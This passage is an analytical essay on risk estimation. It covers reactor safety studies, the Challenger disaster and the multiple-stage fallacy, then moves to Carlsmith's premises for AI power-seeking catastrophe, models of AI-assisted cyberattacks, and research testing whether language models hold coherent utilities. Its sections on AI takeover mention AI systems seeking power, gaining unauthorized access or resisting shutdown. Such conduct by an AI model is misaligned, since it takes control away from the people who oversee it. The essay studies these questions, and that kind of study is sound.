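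WASH-1400 had identified small leaks as an important cause of core damage and correctly predicted that the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. But it included no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread an instrument. It had also examined only two reactors, neither of the same design as the one at Three Mile Island.

Afterwards the NRC paid for studies of human error, fires and earthquakes, which Lewis's group thought WASH-1400 had not dealt with properly. An appendix to WASH-1400 did estimate the risk from a fire like the one in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. That fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It showed that safeguards that looked independent on a diagram could fail together because their cables ran through the same room.

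These changes added branches and dependencies to the trees, which correcting a pump's failure rate could not have done. The trees still depended on their inputs. WASH-1400 had recognized the danger of losing all electrical power, which happened at Fukushima in 2011 when a tsunami disabled the emergency supply and three reactors melted down. An analyst could have added a tsunami to the tree but would also have needed its probability, and Japan's official forecasts had ruled out an earthquake as large as the one that caused the tsunami.

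### Comparing the estimate with the record

The world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four core-melt accidents in that time: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They treat Fukushima's three melted reactors as one accident because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three melts.

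| Record | Core melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Fukushima counted once | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.74 |
| World, Fukushima counted as three | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.74 |
| United States only | 1 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.19 |

If WASH-1400's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year had applied everywhere, the chance of four or more accidents would have been about 0.7%. Rose and Sweeting give a 95% confidence interval of one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, which excludes that rate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) has a similar count of three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

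This isn't quite a fair test, because the study covered two American reactors and no Soviet or early British designs. The American record alone is compatible with its estimate, since a risk of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 17% chance of at least one melt in the country's 3,731 reactor-years. At most, the data support the conclusion that the estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, by a factor of about five. The one-in-a-million belief it replaced was too low by a factor of about 270. Dividing the accident into steps therefore gave a much more accurate estimate than the experts' overall impression.

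Raising every sequence's probability fivefold would make the total fit but leave the sequences' order of importance unchanged, so an engineer would not learn from it to move the cables or raise the sea wall.

Risk depends on how much damage accidents do as well as how often they happen. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million has fallen since the 1970s. But Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in the paper's database. Someone who had added up the losses just before 2011 would have found less than half of the later total, and could not have foreseen the rest from the falling accident rate.

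### The shuttle's two failure rates

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the working engineers said about one in 100 and the managers about one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

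NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was 22% at the engineers' rate and one in 4,000 at the managers' rate. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights overall, or about one every 68 flights.

The managers had evidence against their number before the accident. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets failed, about one in 24. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might halve that rate. Feynman thought that great care might bring it below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have used a requirement as an estimate.

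The estimates for the main engines varied just as widely:

| Source | Chance of engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so that meant one failure per 500 engine-missions, not counting the problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved.

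This method uses near misses as well as disasters. If a failure has a one-in-100,000 chance, almost every flight will be uneventful. But on shuttle flights, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of their radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three, because a seal failed in tests only when it was cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that nobody understood them.

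### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* summarizes the argument as saying that Trump would have to survive six stages, from the early free-for-all to the endgame, with at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance of winning it, while Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the last two stages.

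Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He argues that Silver should have estimated Trump's chance of passing the fifth stage *given that he had already passed the first four*. If Trump had got that far, the reasons for expecting his support to collapse had probably been wrong.

An invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Trump's support is fragile, giving him a 40% chance at each stage, and a 10% chance that it is solid, giving him 95%. Seen from the start, his chance of passing any particular stage is 45.5%. Multiplying six of those gives 0.9%. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

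0.9 × 0.4⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 7.7%

Once he has passed four stages, there is a 78% chance that his support is solid and about a 74% chance that he will pass the last two, which is close to the market's figure. A forecaster could therefore have been right in 2015 to think his nomination unlikely, but wrong to estimate its probability by multiplying six 50% chances together.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that many people give a stage 90% because 99% sounds overconfident to them. Ten stages at 99% multiply to about 90%, but ten at 90% multiply to about 35%, so someone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary because the outcome could happen another way. He recommends avoiding the method altogether.

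*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) also argues that the method systematically gives estimates that are too low, including for AI takeover, though its author was only 75% confident of being largely right.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman disagreed with him in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He thinks listing the steps forces people to consider what has to go right, which makes them less prone to over-optimistic plans.

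The method's defenders are right about the mathematics. For any four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C)

and this holds however many stages there are. The mistakes come from entering the wrong probabilities or treating an optional stage as required. Listing alternatives can mislead in the other direction. Ten independent ways for something to happen, each with a 5% chance, add up to 40%, so someone who wants an event to look likely can keep adding routes.

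### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind for AI in 2021. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. He split the argument into premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

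| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do very serious damage | 65% | 14% |
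| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who reviewed the report, criticized it for the multiple-stage fallacy and put the probability above 75%.

The charge doesn't apply to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, because he asked for the right conditional probabilities, but it could still apply to the numbers he entered. It is difficult to imagine a world in which the first four premises are true, and it isn't obvious whether they would make the fifth more or less likely. Very serious damage by AI might show that people can't control it, or might frighten governments into acting.

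The complaint about overly cautious estimates is easier to test. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points increases the overall risk estimate from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 1.8%. Few people could justify any of these probabilities to within ten points. Carlsmith's revision was therefore well within the uncertainty of his original inputs, and we can't tell from multiplying them whether the risk is nearer 2% or 12%.

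The premises also describe only one path to catastrophe. They leave out people misusing AI, so the 5% covers only part of the danger from AI. Someone who expects a takeover by a route where one of the premises is false would need to add the probability of that route separately.

When people disputed his numbers, Carlsmith replied that they were rough and that he hoped mainly to make the debate more productive. Splitting the estimate into premises does help with that. His figures imply a 38% chance of catastrophe once AI systems have begun seeking power and doing serious damage. A reader who thinks that is much too low or too high has identified where they disagree with him, which would be hard to do from the overall estimate of 5% alone.

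The estimate also changes over time, as it did for Trump. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled gets about 10% by multiplying the probabilities of the other four, unchanged. But how the first two came true may also give them reason to revise those probabilities.

### Adapting the method to AI systems

Analysts have since tried to make this kind of estimate more systematic. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, begin with how AI differs from a reactor. Engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network like that. An AI system may also fail in new ways, or behave differently after further training. The paper compares assessing AI risk to analysing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

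Their framework therefore starts from a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm and work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Because past data are scarce, they estimate each likelihood and severity as a band, typically an order of magnitude wide, instead of a single number.

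Bands show uncertainty better than a figure like 5.1%, but multiplying them soon produces a very wide range. If each of three steps is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of 1,000. Working in both directions should catch some missing paths, but it still depends on what the assessors can imagine.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a better place to try the method, because attacks happen all the time. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere built nine models of such attacks, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. The scenarios run from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets. Each model estimates expected yearly damage as

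attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small changes in these factors compound. Suppose 100 groups each try ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would be about $51 million a year.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself calculated from a chain of steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attacker may have to get into a network, move between machines and then encrypt the files, and the attack fails if any step fails. Some steps have several possible methods, joined by rules like those in a fault tree.

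The researchers first used past attacks, law-enforcement reports and expert advice to estimate the risk without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. One benchmark, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. The other, BountyBench, uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

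Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario in a *Delphi study*, in which people answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again. Language models simulating experts produced estimates in large numbers, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. A computer then drew many random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution for the total.

The language models' probability estimates were largely similar to the human experts'. Their estimates differed more for quantities such as the number of attackers, where the models often predicted much smaller increases. The models' estimates were also less uncertain than the experts', especially for more capable AI. This may only reflect overconfidence, so the models' agreement with each other offers little reassurance.

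In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. This is less informative than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also favoured attacks that were already common, so the list may leave out new kinds of attack that AI makes possible. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

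They compromised in how they handled dependence. An attacker who has moved between two machines will find the next move easier, so they asked experts for a single probability for all uses of a tactic in an attack. They rejected detailed trees of particular networks partly because experts would have had to estimate too many conditional probabilities. Success at different tactics may also have shared causes, such as a skilled attacker or a careless victim, just as solid support helped Trump at every stage. Separating the scenarios by type of attacker and target partly addresses this.

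### What incident data could test

Investigators could use incident records to check each factor of the cyber models separately, by counting active criminal groups, estimating how often they attack and adding up victims' losses. If a model predicts that attacks will double when AI reaches a certain benchmark score, but the number barely changes when it does, that part of the model is wrong, even if the total happens to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench's tasks and Claude 4.5 about 60%, so investigators can soon test the cyber models' predictions for more capable AI.

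Gaps in the records could skew the results of a test. Victims may never notice a failed attack, which makes attackers look more successful than they are, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Defenders use AI too, so losses could stay level while attacks become much more capable.

Reactor data have a similar weakness. Rose and Sweeting found 54 recorded accidents in the United States, whereas the rate elsewhere implied about 15. They couldn't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American records were more complete.

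No such test exists for the last steps of Carlsmith's argument, because nobody can count existential catastrophes. The nearest substitute is Feynman's method of looking for partial failures. If AI systems often tried to gain unauthorized access or avoid being shut down, that would be evidence against very low estimates for the middle premises, but much weaker evidence about whether people could stop them.

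### Whether policy should rely on the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable record or theory, so the estimates rest on forecasters' judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

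A good forecasting record does little to answer them, because the usual scores hardly penalize errors about rare events. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% has practically none. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but it would take a very large number of similar forecasts to tell who was right. Even with reactors, it took thousands of reactor-years to show that an estimate of one in 20,000 was probably too low.

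One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because a regulator who lets a company release a powerful model is treating the danger as acceptable, even if no one has estimated it. Murray and colleagues add that AI companies now mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards without showing how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Publishing specific estimates at least lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

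That is a good argument for making the estimates, but a weaker one for basing laws on the total. In its 1979 policy, the NRC rejected the study's overall figure but kept the component estimates that had enough data behind them. The study's most useful findings, such as the importance of small leaks, were comparisons, which didn't depend on whether the total was off by a factor of five. The study's weak treatment of fires and earthquakes showed that comparisons can be wrong too, but engineers could investigate them one at a time.

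By that standard, some parts of the cyber models could already guide decisions about which defences to strengthen, because they can be checked against real attacks. Very little in an estimate of extinction risk would meet the standard. Carlsmith's premises are still useful for organizing a disagreement, but a law that took effect at an estimated risk of 5% and not at 2% would depend on a difference that nobody can measure.

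## Expected utility as a prediction of what people and AI systems do

Carlsmith's premises about AI systems seeking power are predictions about what those systems will choose. Economists usually predict choices with expected utility theory, and many AI safety researchers expect the same theory to describe advanced AI. The theory has had mixed success in predicting what people choose. Economists can explain some of its failures by changing the probabilities or utilities they enter, but at least one failure remains under every plausible set of utilities.

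### A small bet and a large one

Suppose someone refuses a coin flip that would either lose them $100 or win them $110. The usual explanation is that each extra dollar is worth slightly less to them than the one before, so winning $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this explanation has an absurd consequence, because someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth would also have to refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

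Let u(w) be the utility of having wealth w, and let u′(w) be the marginal utility, meaning the value of one more dollar at that level. Refusing the small bet implies that

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

If marginal utility never rises with wealth, each of the 110 dollars on the left is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars on the right is worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

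u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100)

Marginal utility falls by at least an eleventh, or about 9%, with each additional $210 of wealth. These declines compound, so an extra dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 as much to someone $21,000 richer.

A slightly more precise calculation gives Rabin's result. Suppose the last $100 of the person's wealth is worth one unit of utility. The first $110 they could win is then worth at most one unit. They would refuse the bet again after winning, so each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the $110 before it. Even an infinite prize is therefore worth no more than 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units. For losses, each $200 is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 lost before it. Losing $1,000 therefore reduces utility by at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units, more than any prize can add.

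The result barely depends on assuming that a person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, which nobody could observe. If someone with $290,000 would refuse it only while they had less than $300,000, they would still have to refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win $700,000.

A more serious objection is that people may care about gains and losses instead of total wealth. Suppose that each dollar lost counts twice as much as each dollar gained. The person then refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110 but accepts one to lose $1,000 or win $2,500. Some economists think this is still expected utility theory, because the theory leaves open what utility depends on. Others call it a break with the theory, because the same final outcomes can now lead to different choices. For example, someone who already holds $300 would refuse a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $150, but the same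 person without that $300 would choose a coin flip for $200 or $450 over a certain $300. Either way, the model needs a new term for the person's starting point, so this repair changes its structure.

Changing only the rule for combining probabilities may not help. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

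### The equity premium puzzle

Economists have had more trouble choosing a repair for another failure. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out that American shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation since 1889, while safe short-term debt had returned less than 1%. Investors should demand a higher return for the risk of holding shares, but the standard model could not explain a premium of about six percentage points.

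In that model, a single number, γ, measures how strongly people dislike risk. If owning shares amounts to owning a slice of everything the economy consumes, the premium is roughly γσ², where σ, the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth, was about 3.6%. Mehra and Prescott considered values of γ up to 10 reasonable, and a γ of 10 gives a premium of only 1.3 percentage points.

The model needs a γ of about 46 to match the observed premium. Someone that cautious would accept a guaranteed pay cut of 8.6% to avoid a coin flip between a 10% rise and a 10% cut. Raising γ also makes people who expect to be richer later want to borrow more now, which pushes up interest rates. A γ of 10 implies a safe rate of about 12%. As with the 3.3% failure rate for the pumps, adjusting the number to fit one fact makes the model contradict another.

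Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors feared rare disasters that American data happened not to contain. If a disaster has probability *p* each year and destroys a fraction *b* of consumption, it adds to the premium

p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

Shares lose the fraction *b* just when people are poorest and value each dollar most. Robert Barro supplied numbers for this idea in 2006. He counted 60 falls in output per person of at least 15% in 35 countries during the twentieth century, or 1.7% per country per year, with an average fall of 29%. With a γ of 4, the formula gives:

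| Yearly chance of disaster | Fall in consumption | Predicted premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 points |
| 1.7% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| 1.7% | 40% | 5.1 points |
| 1.7% | 50% | 13.3 points |

This repair keeps people's preferences as they were and mainly changes the probabilities, although Rietz also had to add a crash to the model's list of possible years. Its weakness is that the result depends on the few worst disasters, which are the hardest to measure.

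Other economists changed the model's assumptions about preferences. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated people's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift spending between years, which γ had combined. Their model can therefore describe people as very cautious without implying a safe interest rate of 12%. John Campbell and John Cochrane assumed that people care about how far their consumption exceeds what they are used to. If habit accounts for 95% of consumption, a 1% fall in consumption removes a fifth of the surplus above habit, so even people with a low γ will avoid small risks.

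All of these repairs can produce a large premium, so the size of the premium cannot show which is right. Option prices are a separate test, because some options pay out only after a crash. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin reported in 2011 that these prices confirm that extreme events matter to investors, but imply milder events than Barro's disasters. Their result supports part of the explanation based on probabilities, and an explanation based on preferences remains possible.

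### A theory that can fit anything

An economist can make expected utility theory fit almost any behaviour, given enough freedom to choose the utilities. Suppose someone trades an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple, paying a cent each time. No ranking of the three fruits explains this. But if "an apple after holding a pear" counts as a different outcome from "an apple at the start", the person may have liked each new outcome better. Defenders of the theory can also explain Allais's choices, a famous set of apparent violations, by counting disappointment as part of the outcome.

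*Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) calls expected utility maximization a conceptual framework. It points out that no evidence can refute the framework until someone specifies the acts, states and outcomes, and what utility may depend on. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, which refutes the theory that they maximize their own money, but economists can keep the framework by letting utility depend on fairness too.

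Adding such a taste is reasonable if it also predicts behaviour in other games. The framework makes strong predictions once an analyst fixes the outcomes in advance and assumes that preferences stay the same between choices. For example, ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to choose one outcome from each pair. Only about 3.6 million of those, or one in ten million, are consistent with a ranking of the ten outcomes.

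### The argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility

Some AI safety researchers argue that advanced AI will behave as the theory predicts even if people don't. Their *coherence argument* runs:

1. Theorems show that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility maximization is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy would.
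2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently capable agents as maximizing expected utility.

The fruit trader shows why the first premise is appealing. After three trades, the trader has the original apple back and is three cents poorer. Someone could repeat this *money pump* until the trader ran out of money. The second premise is plausible because developers have an obvious reason to train an AI not to lose money for nothing.

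Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the first premise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem, which states that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that breaks an axiom will follow a dominated strategy, and Thornley argues that none of the other theorems people cite shows this either.

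The disputed axiom is *completeness*, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris to the same job with $100 less pay, but has no preference between either of these and a job in Rome. It isn't indifferent, because if it were indifferent between Rome and the better-paid Paris job, it would prefer Rome to the lower-paid one. The agent might swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for the lower-paid job in Paris, and end up $100 worse off. But it can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It then avoids dominated strategies even though its preferences are still incomplete.

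A defender of the argument could reply that an agent that takes Rome and then refuses the lower-paid job acts just like one that ranked Rome highest all along, but this is true only in hindsight. If the first offer had been different, the agent might have acted as though it ranked Paris highest, so an observer could not have used either ranking to predict its choices. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the first premise more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

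Thornley hopes to use this gap. An AI with complete preferences will often prefer either that people shut it down or that they don't, which gives it a reason to interfere. An AI with no preference between the two might leave the decision to them.

Even if the conclusion is true, it predicts little on its own. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, maximizes some utility function. To conclude that an AI will seek power, one also has to show that its utilities concern lasting features of the world, such as how many resources it controls. Theorems about consistency cannot show this, so researchers have begun to test what AI systems choose.

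### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and followed four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
2. Repeat the question, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the outcomes. A model that always answers "A" then counts as having no preference.
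3. Give each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own mean and variance, and fit these to the answers.
4. Test how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Random answers would produce a cycle like the fruit trader's in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

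Some of the fitted values were disturbing, such as those suggesting that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. On a scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time for every pair.

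This is a strong objection to calling the ranking a deeply held value, but it doesn't make the ranking meaningless. If a model were indifferent, its forced choices should have split evenly. The model may have a slight leaning that it sets aside whenever it can, or developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. Either way, the forced choices poorly predict what it would do when it could treat people equally.

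Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 survey questions about social attitudes. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities stayed stable when they translated their questions, reworded them or relabelled the options. Both results can be right, because a change of wording that shifts an answer from "agree" to "strongly agree" could easily leave a ranking of kayaks and asteroid impacts the same.

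### One ranking or several

A model that contradicts itself might have one set of preferences and apply it inconsistently, or it might have several sets. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These majority choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent.

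Researchers asked seven AI models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, including judging jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should hit. If one ranking with ordinary random errors explained the answers, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C should have chosen A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this condition much too often for chance to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive and an executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

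The test is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it appears, because Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, and such a model can break the condition with a single ranking. If the utilities of A and B vary little but C's varies widely, A might beat B almost always but beat C only 58% of the time. But unequal variances cannot produce a true cycle, so the athlete, the executive and the old woman are still a problem for any single ranking.

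Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted the comparisons they had held back at least as well as one ranking did, and often better. One ranking, which favored saving children and pregnant women, was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required nearly five. But several models' comparisons of American cities by population also required more than one ranking. Some of DeepSeek-R1's rankings placed Denver third and another placed it 41st, when it is 19th. A city has only one population, so multiple rankings can reflect confusion instead of competing values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

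Later tests also gave mixed results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each, and a single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 results. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models scored between 0.957 and the maximum of 1 for avoiding cycles. They did worst on the axiom that adding a third option should not change a preference between the first two.

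### Whether the utilities predict behaviour

A utility function fitted to hypothetical choices is much more useful if it also predicts what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low.

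Other language models judged the entries without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

| First version compared with second | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
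| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences had no detectable effect on how well they wrote, although they clearly could write better or worse. The prize did have some effect, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. The simplest explanation is that answering a question about two outcomes and working towards one of them are separate skills that training has linked only weakly.

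That may not be true of every kind of behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted with it depended on who would receive the donation. Persistence is more relevant than prose quality to safety researchers' concerns, because an AI would need it to pursue a goal over a long period.

Prompts can also change the utilities themselves. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that models that reasoned before answering complied more often. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, came close to maximizing its average winnings. When the researchers told it to act mildly afraid, it never gambled. It also strongly preferred bets with known odds to otherwise equal bets with unknown odds, which expected utility theory does not predict.

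### Random errors and systematic ones

An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make systematic errors. If it had no stable goal, its errors would be more scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero.

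The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of them, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the ones with longer reasoning were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent, or slightly less.

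Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. However, incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The model has become less erratic, but its incoherence is higher because its systematic errors shrank faster.

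The tasks also had correct answers that the models had no apparent reason to avoid. A model that makes scattered mistakes on a physics question may still have goals, just as a chess player who blunders may still want to win. Hägele and colleagues accept that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors disappear. The commercial models they tested all date from 2025, and newer ones can work on far longer tasks.

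### New utilities, a new model or more capable systems

Analysts could respond to these results by giving the models more complicated utilities, such as one utility function for Qwen3 when it is frightened and another when it is calm. This is reasonable if a few such adjustments predict behaviour under new prompts. If every prompt needs its own utilities, the theory no longer predicts anything, as happened with the fruit trader.

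Replacing the single agent with a mixture of rankings has better support, because the mixture often predicted choices that analysts had not used to fit it. But the mixture still describes only answers to questions, so it would not explain why Zhou and Ackerman's models had such consistent preferences and did nothing to satisfy them. Explaining that requires a model of agency in which an agent can state a preference without acting on it.

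It might also be too early to judge whether expected utility theory predicts what AI systems do. The coherence argument concerns highly capable agents. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which people could exploit language models with Dutch books and money pumps, so present models do not meet the argument's second premise. Reasoning and scale have made models' choices more consistent in several tests, so future systems may fit the theory better. But supporters of this reply can repeat it after every failure unless they specify how capable a system has to be before its behaviour counts as evidence.

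Researchers could fit utilities to each new model's stated choices and publish predictions of what it will do in long tasks where nobody mentions preferences. If the predictions improve from one generation to the next, waiting for more capable systems was the right response. If the stated choices keep becoming more consistent but predict actions no better, expected utility will not predict the behavior of more capable systems any better, and safety researchers will need to study the models' actions instead of their stated preferences.

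## Whether losses can count against expected utility as a rule

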